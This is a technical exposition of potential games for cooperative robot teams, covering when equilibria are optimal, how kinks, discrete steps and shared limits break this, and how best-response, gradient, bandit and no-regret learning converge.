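Joint concavity is sufficient but not necessary for every equilibrium to maximize the potential. When agents' actions have no limits and the potential is smooth, its slope in every agent's action is zero at an equilibrium, so it is enough that every such flat point is a maximum. Functions with this property are called incave. For example, −log(1 + x² + y²) is not concave, because it levels off far from its peak, but its only flat point is the peak. *On the Connectedness of Sublevel Sets in Invex Optimization* (2026) shows that if such a potential also decreases at infinity, the game has an equilibrium and its equilibria form one connected set. Establishing that a potential is incave is usually harder than checking that it is concave.

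### Rewards with a kink

Krishnan K.S. and colleagues give an example in which two agents choose x and y between −100 and 100 and share the reward

5 − |x + y| − 0.1(x² + y²).

In one example, two robots push a crate from opposite sides. The crate should stay still, so any net force lowers the team's reward, as does the energy each robot uses. The best joint action is (0, 0), where neither robot pushes and the team's reward is 5.

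At (4, −4), the robots push against each other with equal force and get 1.8. If the first robot eases off to 3 while the second keeps pushing, the crate moves. Using less energy adds 0.7 to the reward, but the net force subtracts 1, so the reward falls to 1.5. If both eased off to 3, the reward would rise to 3.2, but neither can do that alone. At a general point (t, −t), easing off adds at most 0.2|t| to the reward per unit of force through lower energy use and subtracts 1 through the net force, so every such point with |t| up to 5 is an equilibrium.

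The reward is strictly concave, so the failure must come from the kink, where x + y = 0. The proof adds the agents' separate slopes to get the slope of a joint move, which is valid only for a smooth function. At (4, −4), the reward changes at a rate of −0.2 when either robot eases off alone, so adding the slopes gives −0.4 for both easing off together. The reward actually rises at a rate of 1.6, because the net force stays at zero and incurs no penalty. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) states that a game of costs with a continuous, strictly convex potential has a unique equilibrium, but the crate game shows that the potential must also be smooth.

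In simulations by Krishnan K.S. and colleagues, the agents started from five points and took turns making best responses. Each time they stopped on the line where the forces cancel. The first agent's opening move cancelled the second agent's force, and neither moved again. From (10, −1) they ended at (1, −1) with a reward of 4.8, but from (10, 5) they ended at (−5, 5) with a reward of 0.

Every equilibrium still maximizes the potential when concave rewards have kinks, provided each kink involves only one agent's action. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove this for games where each agent's reward is the sum of two concave terms, a smooth one shared by all agents and one that depends only on the agent's own action and may have kinks. They apply the result to people who feel a loss more sharply than an equal gain, whose rewards have a kink where gains turn into losses. The proof works because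 a kink in one agent's own term has the same effect whether or not the others move, so the slope of the potential along a joint move is still the sum of its slopes along each agent's separate move.

An engineer can remove a shared kink by smoothing it. In the crate game, this could mean replacing |x + y| with √((x + y)² + δ²), where δ is a small number. The new reward is smooth and strictly concave, and its only equilibrium is (0, 0). In general, the team loses at most δ in reward at the new equilibrium. But a small δ slows progress. With δ = 0.1, the first robot's best response to −4 is about 3.88, so the robots approach (0, 0) in small steps.

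Krishnan K.S. and colleagues propose a different remedy, called minorization-maximization. In each round, the agents replace the potential P by a simpler or safer function that never exceeds P and equals it at the current joint action z. They then move to the maximum of this function. P cannot fall, because its new value is at least the new function's maximum, which is at least the old value of P. The version they analyze uses

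P(x) − β‖x − z‖²,

where ‖x − z‖ is the distance from the current joint action and β sets how strongly the function discourages long moves. In the crate game with β = 0.1, the forces halve in each round.

| Round | Joint action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, −4) | 1.8 |
| 1 | (2, −2) | 4.2 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 4.8 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.5) | 4.95 |

The method provably converges to a maximum of any concave potential of this type, and does so exponentially fast if the potential includes a strongly concave term, which the energy cost provides here.

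The guarantee depends on a coordinator, because the agents have to maximize over all their actions jointly. If each robot at (4, −4) maximized the new function over its own force only, neither would change it, since easing off alone lowers P and the extra term lowers the total further. Krishnan K.S. and colleagues also simulated a version in which three robots take turns, each maximizing over its own position, to meet at a point on a grid. The robots met, and two of them arrived much earlier than they did under a gradient method, but the convergence proof does not cover this version.

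### Actions that come in steps

Convexity of the action sets matters too. Suppose two robots raise the two ends of a table to heights x and y between 0 and 3. They share the reward x + y − 2(x − y)², which is jointly concave, favors height and penalizes tilt. If the robots can stop at any height, the only equilibrium is (3, 3), where the reward is 6. If both ends start on the floor, a robot that raises its end by 0.25 gains 0.25 for height and loses 0.125 for tilt, and the other robot then has a reason to raise its end too.

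If the lifting gear moves only in whole units, a robot that raises its end alone gains 1 from the height and loses 2 from the tilt. So (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) are also equilibria, and the robots may never lift the table. In this example, any step smaller than 0.5 restores the single equilibrium.

### Limits that the agents share

The last condition fails whenever agents draw on the same limited resource. Suppose two robots send amounts x and y of data over one radio channel, where x and y are non-negative and x + y is at most 1. The second robot's data is worth twice as much, so the team's reward is x + 2y. Every way of filling the channel is an equilibrium, because neither robot can send more and either would lower the reward by sending less. The team gets 1 at the equilibrium (1, 0), but 2 at the optimum, (0, 1).

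The reward is linear, so it is smooth and concave. The proof fails because it compares (1, 0) with (0, 1) by moving one agent at a time, and the second robot cannot move to 1 while the first is still at 1. Economists call an equilibrium under shared limits a generalized Nash equilibrium.

If the second robot's data were worth K times as much, the equilibrium at (1, 0) would give the team only 1/K of the optimum. *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (Kulkarni, 2019) similarly concludes that when agents with separate rewards divide a limited resource, the worst generalized Nash equilibrium can have an efficiency of zero.

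The usual remedy is to put a price on the limit. An agent's shadow price is what it would gain from a slightly looser limit. At (1, 0), an extra unit of capacity is worth 1 to the first robot and 2 to the second. An equilibrium at which all agents face the same shadow price is called a variational equilibrium. Li, Pavel and colleagues (2026) describe this as the absence of price discrimination in *On the Convergence of Discrete-Time Primal-Dual Algorithm for Distributed GNE Seeking*. In the radio example, only (0, 1) qualifies, at a price of 2. At that price, the second robot is willing to use the capacity but the first is not, because a unit is worth only 1 to it.

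*A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) shows why this helps in a potential game. At a variational equilibrium, the potential has no positive slope along any joint move that respects the shared limits. In the proof of the theorem, adding up the agents' conditions gave the same inequality. If the potential is concave and the limits allow a convex set of joint actions, the last step of that proof still works, so the equilibrium is optimal.

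Agents might find the price by adjusting it in rounds. For example, let the reward be x + 2y − (x² + y²)/2 and the limit be x + y ≤ 2. If each robot subtracts a price λ for every unit it sends, the best responses are x = 1 − λ and y = 2 − λ. The price starts at 0 and rises by (x + y − 2)/4 in each round.

| Price | x | y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.625 | 2.25 |
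| 0.4375 | 0.5625 | 1.5625 | 2.125 |

The price approaches 0.5 and the robots approach the optimum, (0.5, 1.5), which is worth 2.25. Without a price, they could have stopped anywhere between (0, 2) and (1, 1), and each of those endpoints is worth 2.

*Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) treats the price as the action of a virtual player. In the algorithm that Li, Pavel and their co-authors study, each agent instead keeps its own copy of the price and compares it with its neighbors' copies until they agree. They prove that if the limit is linear, a small enough fixed step size works from any starting point. If the limit is curved, the step size has to be chosen for the starting point, and in their two-agent example every fixed step size fails from some starting prices. The proofs also require a condition that, for potential games, amounts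 to strong concavity. The radio example does not satisfy it because its reward is linear.

Tatarenko and colleagues replace prices with a smooth penalty that is zero when the agents respect the limit and grows as they exceed it. A penalty with a fixed weight is not enough because it is almost flat near the limit. In the priced example, a penalty of 5 times the square of the excess would leave the total at about 2.05. The method must therefore keep increasing the penalty's weight relative to the reward, which gives the limit priority. Tatarenko and colleagues prove that the squared distance to the variational equilibrium shrinks at least in proportion to 1/t after t steps if the limits and the action sets are linear. For curved limits, the rate for their centralized version is 1/t^(2/3).

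Agents that follow prices or penalties can exceed the limit on the way to an equilibrium, as the robots in the table do in every round. That is unacceptable if the limit prevents collisions. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses a barrier instead. Each agent adds to its reward a small multiple of the logarithm of the remaining room under the limit. This term falls without bound as the room runs out. All agents then follow the slopes of their own rewards simultaneously, taking smaller steps near the limit, and they never cross it. The number of rounds they need to get within ε of an equilibrium is proportional to at most 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for a similar method without shared limits.

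Their result also covers limits that allow a non-convex set of joint actions, but it guarantees only an equilibrium. In one of their simulations, two agents contribute x and y between 0 and 1 to a task, and the product xy may not exceed 0.15. The reward is x + y minus penalties for unequal and for high contributions. If both penalties have a weight of 0.1, the agents can be stuck at about (0.39, 0.39), where the reward is 0.74, although it is 0.98 at (1, 0.15). Equal shadow prices do not help, because the agents are in identical positions at (0.39, 0.39) and already face the same price. Under the barrier method, agents who start with equal contributions follow identical slopes and stay equal, so they approach the worse of these two equilibria.

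## Which ways of updating reach the optimum, and how fast?

If a team's reward is smooth and jointly concave, every equilibrium is a team optimum. Whether the agents reach one, and how fast, depends on how they update their actions.

### Taking turns

When agents take turns playing best responses, they perform what optimization researchers call coordinate ascent, in which one variable at a time moves to its best value while the others stay fixed. In the load example with two robots that start at zero, the first moves are as follows.

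| Moves so far | Efforts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −100 |
| 1 | (5, 0) | −50 |
| 2 | (5, 2.5) | −37.5 |
| 3 | (3.75, 2.5) | −34.4 |
| 4 | (3.75, 3.125) | −33.6 |

The optimal reward is −33.3. Each move cuts the remaining shortfall to a quarter, because the errors in effort halve with each move and the shortfall depends on their squares. For example, if one robot's effort is 1 above its optimum, the other's best response is 0.5 below its own optimum.

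Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove that turn-taking reaches the optimum whenever the shared part of the reward is smooth and the potential is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downward at some minimum rate ρ in every direction. Each best response raises the potential, which has a maximum, so the gains must shrink to zero. A best response that moves an agent by a distance d gains at least ρd²/2, so the moves shrink to zero too. At any point the agents approach this way, no agent can gain by moving alone, so that point is an equilibrium and therefore the optimum.

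### Moving at the same time

Now suppose three robots share the load and all respond simultaneously. From zero, each raises its effort to 5. The total is then 15, and each robot drops back to 0 because the other two already supply 10. The efforts alternate between 0 and 5 forever. Both joint actions are worth −100, while the optimum of 2.5 each is worth −25.

Finite games have similar cycles, but here the reward is strictly concave and the game has only one equilibrium. The robots fail to settle because they overshoot. Each fills half of the gap it finds, so three robots together fill one and a half times the gap. Starting close to the optimum does not help, since three robots at 2.6 go to 2.4 and then back to 2.6. With four robots, whose optimum is 2 each, a small common error grows by half in every round. Their efforts go from 2.1 to 1.85, 2.225 and 1.66, and end up alternating between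 0 and 5. Two robots settle because their common error halves in every round.

Economists met this problem in Cournot competition, where firms choose how much of the same product to make and the price falls as total output rises. If the price is 10 minus total output and production is free, a firm's best response is half of what remains after subtracting the other firms' output from 10, as for the robots. The firms compete, but their game has an exact potential equal to half the robots' shared reward plus a constant. In *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) credit Palander and Theocharis with finding that simultaneous best responses converge for two firms, oscillate steadily for three and become unstable for more. Those early analyses allowed output to be negative. Liu and colleagues prove that when output cannot be negative and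 the price is linear, play always ends at an equilibrium or in a cycle of two rounds, even if the firms' costs differ.

### How large a step is safe

The cure is to move less far. In gradient play, each agent moves its action a small step in the direction that raises its own reward:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + η ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ,

where η is the step size. In a game with an exact potential, the agents' slopes are also the potential's, so the separate moves add up to gradient ascent on the potential. In the load example the rule becomes

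xᵢ ← xᵢ + 2η(10 − S − xᵢ),

where S is the total effort. Adding this up over N robots shows that each round multiplies the error in the total by 1 − 2(N + 1)η. Subtracting one robot's rule from another's shows that the difference between their efforts is multiplied by 1 − 2η. As long as no effort hits its limit, the robots converge from every starting point exactly when both factors lie strictly between −1 and 1, which requires

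0 < η < 1/(N + 1).

Simultaneous best response is the same rule with η = 1/4, because each robot's best response, (10 − the others' total)/2, equals xᵢ + (10 − S − xᵢ)/2. The limit on η is 1/3 for two robots, 1/4 for three and 1/5 for four, so at η = 1/4 two robots converge, three cycle and four are unstable. The table shows each robot's effort when three robots start at zero.

| Step size | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
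|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.96 | 2.18 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.04 | 2.18 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The step-size limit shrinks as the team grows because when N robots all make the same move, the total changes N times as much as when one robot makes it. For any smooth concave reward, a constant step size below 2/L is safe, where L is the fastest rate at which the slope can change in any direction. In the load example, L is 2(N + 1). *Asymmetric Network Games* (2025) includes a similar limit, 1/L, among its conditions for simultaneous gradient play in games that only approximately have a potential.

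Robots that use best responses can choose to move only part of the way toward them. In the load example, any fraction below 4/(N + 1) works, so for three robots any fraction less than 1 works. For concave rewards in general, moving 1/N of the way never lowers the reward. The resulting joint action is the average of N joint actions, each with one agent making its full best response while the others stay put. Each of these is worth at least as much as the starting point, so by concavity their average is too.

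Large teams can take bigger steps if few agents affect one another directly. If the reward is a sum of concave terms, each involving at most ω agents, applying the same averaging to each term shows that moving 1/ω of the way is safe, however large the team. *Parallel Coordinate Descent Methods for Big Data Optimization* (2012) bases its analysis on this kind of sparse coupling. Its methods range from one update at a time to full gradient steps, and the main term in its time bound falls in proportion to the average number of updates per round.

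### How fast they get there

With exact slopes and a strongly concave reward, gradient play with a suitable constant step cuts the error by at least a fixed factor in every round. The factor depends on L/ρ, the ratio of the reward's largest curvature to its smallest. In the load example ρ is 2, so the ratio is N + 1. The best constant step size is 1/(N + 2), which multiplies the error by at most N/(N + 2) per round. At that rate, three robots need about 9 rounds to reduce the error to 1% of its initial value, nine robots need 23, and 99 robots need 230.

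Turn-taking needs fewer moves than gradient play but more time. In a team of N robots, a best response by a randomly chosen robot removes on average at least 1/(2N) of the shortfall in reward. For 99 robots, about 1,800 such moves are enough to reduce the expected shortfall to a ten-thousandth of its initial value, which corresponds to an error of about 1% in effort. Gradient play takes about 23,000 individual moves to do the same, but 99 of them happen at once. Random turns suit robots that need to limit computing or communication, unless the team is short of time, when simultaneous steps are better.

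A fixed order of turns can be much worse than a random one. In *Worst-case Complexity of Cyclic Coordinate Descent*, Sun and Ye (2016) constructed quadratic functions of n variables on which a fixed order takes about n times as much computation as gradient descent and n² times as much as random turns. Every fixed order is equally slow on their example, and small changes to the numbers do not remove the slowdown. In their experiments on dozens of kinds of random problems, however, a fixed order was almost always much faster than gradient descent, a mismatch between theory and practice that they regard as unexplained.

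If the reward is concave but not strongly concave, it can be so flat near its maximum that progress slows there. With the reward −(S − 10)⁴, for instance, when the shortfall in effort shrinks to a tenth of its size, the slope shrinks to a thousandth. The standard guarantee for gradient play with step size 1/L is that after k rounds the team's reward is within LR²/(2k) of the optimum, where R is the distance from the starting point to the nearest optimum. Halving this gap may require doubling the total number of rounds, whereas under strong concavity it takes a fixed number of extra rounds.

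Turn-taking has a guarantee of the same 1/k form. Kamri, Glineur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Worst-Case Analysis of Cyclic Block Coordinate Descent type Algorithms*, used a computer to search for the functions on which the method does worst. Their bound on the error after a given number of full cycles grows in proportion to the number of agents, whereas the best earlier formula grew with the cube of that number. They also proved that the worst-case error after K cycles with p agents is at least p times that of gradient descent after pK steps, which disproves a more optimistic bound in the literature.

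Momentum can reduce the error faster than 1/k. *Accelerated, Parallel and Proximal Coordinate Descent* (Fercoq and Richtárik, 2013) uses it while updating all variables at once, and obtains an error proportional to 1/(k + 1)². The constant in this error grows with the average number of variables in each term of the objective, so weakly coupled teams gain most.

### Noise and delay

Real robots measure slopes imperfectly. With a constant step size, random errors keep the team hovering near the optimum instead of settling on it. If each of two robots in the load example measures its slope with a random error of standard deviation 1, a step size of 0.1 typically leaves their joint action about 0.2 from the optimum. A step size of 0.01 reduces this distance to about 0.06, but the difference between the robots' efforts then shrinks by only 2% per round instead of 20%.

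The usual compromise is to start with large steps and reduce them over time. Under strong concavity, the expected squared distance to the optimum can then fall in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that this rate is optimal for strongly monotone games, which include every game with a smooth, strongly concave potential. *The Harder Path* (2026) gives the same rate for noisy slopes and, for exact slopes, an error that shrinks by a fixed factor each round. Under plain concavity with noisy slopes, the standard guarantee is that the shortfall in reward falls in proportion to 1/√T.

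Outdated information lowers the step-size limit. If the robots in the load example calculate their slopes from efforts that are one round old, the limit halves to 1/(2(N + 1)). For three robots this is 0.125, the step size that reached the optimum in a single round in the table above. With the delay, that step size makes every robot's effort cycle through 0, 2.5, 5, 5, 2.5 and 0. A delay of ten rounds cuts the original limit by about 93%, to 0.019.

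### Agents that see only their reward

Often an agent cannot calculate a slope. A wind turbine that slows the wind for the turbines behind it can measure its own power output, but the airflow is too complex to give a usable formula. Researchers call such measurements bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns about slot machines only from their payouts.

An agent can still estimate its slope by experimenting. Suppose its action is a single number xᵢ. In each round it flips a coin to choose a direction μᵢ, either +1 or −1, plays xᵢ + δμᵢ for some small δ, and observes the reward. Its estimate of the slope is the reward times μᵢ/δ.

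Suppose two robots in the load example are both at 2 and experiment with δ = 0.5. The slope for each is 8. The reward is −37.5 if both go up, −53.5 if both go down, and −44.5 if they go in opposite directions. The first robot's four possible estimates are −75, −89, 89 and 107. These average exactly 8, but each is off by more than ten times the slope.

*The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) analyzes this rule for games with strongly monotone slopes. After k rounds, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium is at most A/(δ²k) + Bδ², where A and B are constants. A small δ makes the slope estimates noisier because the agent divides by it, while a large δ biases them by averaging over a wide range of actions. With the best choice of δ, the number of rounds needed to bring the expected squared distance below ε grows in proportion to d²/ε², where d is the total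 number of variables that the agents control.

The method requires the agents to experiment independently. If two robots use the same random number generator with the same starting value, they always go up or down together. Each robot's slope estimate is then either −75 or 107, which averages 16, the sum of both robots' slopes rather than its own slope. Since their updates are identical, the difference between their efforts never changes. Robots that start at (6, 0) end near (6.33, 0.33), worth −51.3, instead of reaching the optimum of −33.3. Making δ smaller does not remove the bias. Tang and colleagues study a hostile version of this problem, in which one player picks up a noisy signal of the other's random choices and links its own experiments to that signal. The victim follows its usual rule and ends up near a different resting point. Possible defenses include masking the random choices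 and putting the players out of step.

Lin and colleagues designed a rule under which the expected squared distance to the equilibrium falls in proportion to n/√T, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of variables in an agent's action. The best earlier rate was T^(−1/3). Even a single agent optimizing alone cannot beat 1/√T with this kind of feedback, so playing with others adds little difficulty. The rule also guarantees each agent the best possible growth rate of regret, the standard measure of learning performance, even if the others behave arbitrarily. Lin and colleagues also report an earlier proof that a related rule still converges when rewards arrive late, as long as the delays are not too long, but that proof gives no rate.

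Measuring the reward twice per round removes much of the noise. If the robots in the example play xᵢ + δμᵢ and then xᵢ − δμᵢ, and divide the difference in reward by 2δ, the first robot's estimate is either 16 or 0, and its average is still 8.

*Zeroth-Order Feedback Optimization for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Ren and Li, 2020) uses paired readings for teams whose members each measure only their own cost and pass the numbers to their neighbors. If the average cost is convex and the measurements are exact, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the lowest average cost grows as d/ε². With noisy measurements it grows as d²/ε³ or d²/ε⁴, depending on whether the agents know a region inside their limits that contains the optimum. Slow communication multiplies all of these round counts.

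Sometimes agents don't even need to know the size of their rewards. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) lets each agent learn only which of two nearby actions is better. In an ordinal potential game, that comparison also shows which action gives the higher potential. The paper proves that agents who follow these comparisons reach an equilibrium with probability 1 if they shrink both their steps and the gap between the actions they compare. The steps must shrink slowly enough that the agents can still cover any distance.

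### Why no regret is not enough

Many learning rules bound an agent's regret, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single fixed action in every round. A rule is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero, or stays below zero, whatever the other agents do. When every agent follows such a rule, their long-run distribution of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are distributions that no agent would gain by leaving for one fixed action chosen in advance. In some games with smooth, strictly concave rewards, these equilibria include poor ones.

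Suppose two agents choose x and y between −1 and 1 and share the reward

−(x² + y² + 1.6xy)/2.

The optimum is (0, 0), worth 0, and it is the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose a fair coin chooses between (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each worth −0.2. If the first agent plays a fixed x instead, the second agent still plays 1 half of the time and −1 the other half, so the product term averages to zero. The expected value is then −(x² + 1)/2, which is at most −0.5. Neither agent can therefore improve on −0.2 by switching to a fixed action, so this distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

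Some no-regret rules would keep agents there. An agent could alternate between 1 and −1 for as long as its partner plays the opposite, and switch to a standard no-regret rule as soon as the partner stops. This is a no-regret rule whatever the partner does, yet two such agents earn −0.2 in every round.

The coin is not a correlated equilibrium, because an agent can gain by reacting to its recommendation. An agent told to play 1 can infer that the other will play −1, and would raise its reward to −0.18 by playing 0.8. *Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium* (Fang, Deshwal and Yu, 2025) states a theorem that the two kinds of equilibrium coincide in games like this one. The coin is a counterexample. The proof replaces an agent's varying responses with an average response, which still depends on what the others do, but treats that average as a fixed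 action.

Gradient play moves away from the coin's outcomes because it follows the slope of the reward. With a step size of 1, agents at (1, −1) move to (0.8, −0.8), then (0.64, −0.64), and on toward the optimum, while the reward rises from −0.2 to −0.128 and then −0.082. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) describes Ahunbay's general guarantee behind this. If all agents use the same, suitably declining step sizes, then for a large class of functions of the joint action, including the shared reward in the example, the average rate at which gradient play increases the function tends to zero. At both of the coin's outcomes, gradient play would increase the reward at a rate of 0.08, so the coin cannot be the long-run distribution of such play.

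No-regret rules are enough if the optimum is the only coarse correlated equilibrium. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, give a test for this. A joint action a* is the only coarse correlated equilibrium if there are positive weights γᵢ such that, for every other joint action a,

Σ γᵢ [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(a*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] < 0.

The term in brackets is agent i's reward at a minus the reward it would get by switching to a*ᵢ. If a distribution of play sometimes departs from a*, the weighted sum is negative on average, so at least one agent would do better by always playing its part of a*. In finite games, the condition is also necessary for a joint action to be the only coarse correlated equilibrium.

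In the example, the sum with equal weights is 0.6 at (1, −1), so the test fails. If the coefficient of xy is b instead of 1.6, the reward is strictly concave for b between −2 and 2, but it passes the test only for b between −1 and 1. When b is at least 1, the fair coin is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

The load example is exactly on the border between having one coarse correlated equilibrium and having more than one. Two robots could alternate between (6.67, 0) and (0, 6.67), which gives −55.6 in every round. The best fixed effort for either robot, given the other's alternation, is 3.33, which would also average −55.6, so neither robot has regret. If the effort penalty has any weight greater than 1, the optimum becomes the only coarse correlated equilibrium, for any number of robots. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg list linear Cournot markets with strictly convex costs among the games with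 a unique coarse correlated equilibrium, so the parallel with Cournot competition holds here too.

This condition is unnecessary for very large populations. Koessler and colleagues study games in which a convex potential describes the costs and there are so many agents, such as drivers choosing routes, that none noticeably affects the rest. They prove that every coarse correlated equilibrium is then a mixture of ordinary equilibria, all of which have the same costs. One driver switching routes leaves the traffic unchanged, so the driver's saving depends only on the slope of the potential. The condition that no driver prefers a fixed route therefore bounds the slope directly, and convexity implies that every outcome in the mixture minimizes the potential and so is an equilibrium. In these games, drivers whose regret vanishes have the equilibrium travel costs on average.

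## How is a multi-robot task turned into such a game?

An engineer applying the model to a real task chooses how to write the team's reward and which actions it depends on. These choices determine whether the reward is concave. The engineer also chooses what quantity each robot tries to increase, which need not be the team's reward.

### Tasks with a concave reward

In a rendezvous task, robots have to meet. Suppose two robots stand at 0 and 12 on a line and choose new positions x and y, with the shared reward

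−k(x − y)² − x² − (y − 12)².

Two robots that start at 0 and 12 on a line and try to meet can share the reward −k(x₁ − x₂)² − x₁² − (x₂ − 12)², where x₁ and x₂ are the positions they choose. The first term penalizes the gap between them, and the other two penalize travel. Each term is minus the square of a linear expression, so the reward is jointly concave for any positive k. A robot's best response is a weighted average of its own starting point and its partner's position. With k = 1, the robots stop at 4 and 8. In general, they stop 12/(1 + 2k) apart, which is about 0.57 when k = 10. Consensus tasks have the same form, with more robots, gap penalties between some of the pairs, and perhaps a speed or a heading in place of a position.

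Squaring the distances matters because a penalty proportional to distance can leave robots stuck before they all agree. Chapman, Rogers and colleagues describe a version of consensus with such a penalty in *A unifying framework for iterative approximate best–response algorithms*. Its reward is also concave, but it has a kink wherever two linked agents meet. Suppose three robots stand at 0 and three at 10, all linked within their own group, with a single link between the groups. The team's reward is −10. If the robot at 0 that has the outside link moves toward the other group alone, it gains 1 per unit of distance on that link but loses 2 on the links to its companions, so it stays, and so does everyone else. With squared distances, the same robot would move to 3.33, the average of its three neighbors' positions, and the groups would gradually merge.

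Dividing search time is concave because searching has diminishing returns. Suppose two robots have one unit of time each to search two sites, where the objects to be found are worth 10 and 4. If the robots spend a total time t at a site, they find its object with probability 1 − exp(−t), which means that each further moment of searching has the same chance of success as long as the object is still missing. With total times t₁ and t₂, the team's expected reward is

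10(1 − exp(−t₁)) + 4(1 − exp(−t₂)).

At the best split, a little more time would bring the same gain at either site, so 10 exp(−t₁) = 4 exp(−t₂). This gives t₁ − t₂ = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Since the times add up to 2, t₁ is about 1.46 and t₂ is about 0.54.

| Time at the first site | Time at the second site | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 8.65 |
| 1.46 | 0.54 | 9.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 8.85 |
| 0 | 2 | 3.46 |

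The task becomes a game when each robot chooses how much of its own time to give the first site. The reward is then a sum of concave functions of the total times, so it is jointly concave, and by the theorem proved earlier every equilibrium is a team optimum. If both robots start by spending all their time at the first site, the first one to respond shifts 0.54 units to the second site, which brings the team to its optimum. Many divisions of labor are optimal. For example, one robot may stay at the first site while the other splits its time, or both may split their time in the same way.

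Travel between the sites can make the reward non-concave. A robot that stays at one site loses no time to travel, but if it plans to spend even a little time at the other, it loses a fixed amount on the way. If the trip takes more than about 0.2 units of time, no split is worth as much as one robot at each site, and the task becomes one of assigning whole robots to sites.

### Tasks without one

If identical robots have to spread out, their reward cannot be jointly concave in their positions. Suppose two robots should watch posts at 0 and 10. The joint actions (0, 10) and (10, 0) are equally good because the robots are interchangeable. Concavity would require the midpoint, (5, 5), to be at least as good, but there both robots stand at 5 and watch neither post. The same argument rules out concavity for most sensor coverage rewards.

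Collision avoidance breaks concavity for a similar reason. Two robots that meet head-on in a wide corridor can both keep right or both keep left. At the midpoint between these two solutions, both drive straight ahead and collide.

Many of these tasks are still potential games. Chapman and colleagues study a broad family called distributed constraint optimization, in which each agent sets its own variable and the team earns a payoff for every constraint that the variables satisfy. They show that a game built from local interactions is a potential game if each local interaction is one, so all the problems in this family are potential games. The equilibria, however, are only local optima. Chapman and colleagues consider this acceptable in many systems, because methods that always find the best solution need messages or computation that grow exponentially with some feature of the problem. For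 tracking a moving target, a good solution found quickly may be more useful than the best solution found later.

### Assigning whole robots

Diminishing returns have a discrete form, called submodularity, which gives a weaker guarantee than concavity. In the definition that Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *United We Stand*, use for teams of data-gathering robots, a function f of sets is submodular if, for every set X inside a larger set Y and every element z outside Y,

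f(X ∪ {z}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {z}) − f(Y).

Here the elements are assignments, such as "robot 1 goes to site 1". In the search example, the first robot at the first site adds 6.32 to the team's reward, and a second robot there adds only 2.33.

If the reward is submodular, an empty team earns nothing, and adding an assignment never lowers the reward, then every Nash equilibrium of the common-reward game earns at least half of the optimal reward. Adrian Vetta proved a more general version in 2002.

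To see why, let A be the set of assignments at an equilibrium and B the set at an optimum. Write A₋ᵢ for A without robot i's assignment, and bᵢ for the assignment that robot i has in B. Now add the optimal assignments to A one by one, as if each robot had a double to send to its optimal post. The final set contains all of B, so it is worth at least f(B). Because of diminishing returns, each bᵢ adds no more to this growing set than it would add to A₋ᵢ. Therefore

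f(B) ≤ f(A) + Σ [f(A₋ᵢ ∪ {bᵢ}) − f(A₋ᵢ)].

Since A is an equilibrium, robot i cannot raise the reward by switching to bᵢ, so each term in the sum is at most f(A) − f(A₋ᵢ), the contribution of its assignment in A. These contributions add up to at most f(A), because a robot contributes least when it joins last. So f(B) ≤ 2f(A).

No better fraction holds in general. Suppose three sites are worth 10, 9 and 1 to the first robot that visits them. Robot 1 can reach the sites worth 10 and 9, and robot 2 can reach those worth 10 and 1. If robot 1 takes the 10 and robot 2 takes the 1, the team earns 11. This is an equilibrium, because if either robot alone switched sites, the total would fall to 10. The optimum is 19, which the team earns when robot 1 takes the 9 and robot 2 takes the 10. If the two smaller sites are worth 9.9 and 0.1 instead, the team earns 10.1 at the equilibrium, just over half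 the optimum of 19.9.

### What each robot tries to raise

Suppose now that one visit collects everything at a site, so two robots together earn 14 at separate sites and 10 if both go to the first. The engineer could give each robot the full team reward, or the difference reward, which is the team's reward minus what it would have been without that robot. The engineer could also split each site's value equally among the robots that visit it.

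| | Both at the first site | One at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Team's reward | 10 | 14 |
| Difference reward | 0 each | 10 and 4 |
| Equal shares | 5 each | 10 and 4 |

Under the team's reward or the difference reward, a robot that leaves the crowded first site gains 4. Under equal shares it loses 1, because it gives up 5 to get 4, so both robots stay at the first site. If they start at separate sites under equal shares, the one at the second site moves to join the other.

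All three designs give potential games. Smyrnakis and Veres (2018), in *Fictitious play for cooperative action selection in robot teams*, write the difference reward as

rᵢ = R(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − R(x⁰ᵢ, x₋ᵢ),

where R is the team's reward and x⁰ᵢ is a fixed reference action that stands in for the robot's absence. The second term does not depend on what the robot does, so the potential is the team's reward, exactly as when every robot receives the full reward.

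Equal shares make this a congestion game, and its potential adds up shares the way the potential in the two-corridor example adds up travel times. The potential is 10 + 5 = 15 with both robots at the first site and 10 + 4 = 14 with one at each site. The robots maximize a potential, but its maximum has both of them at the first site, which is the wrong joint action.

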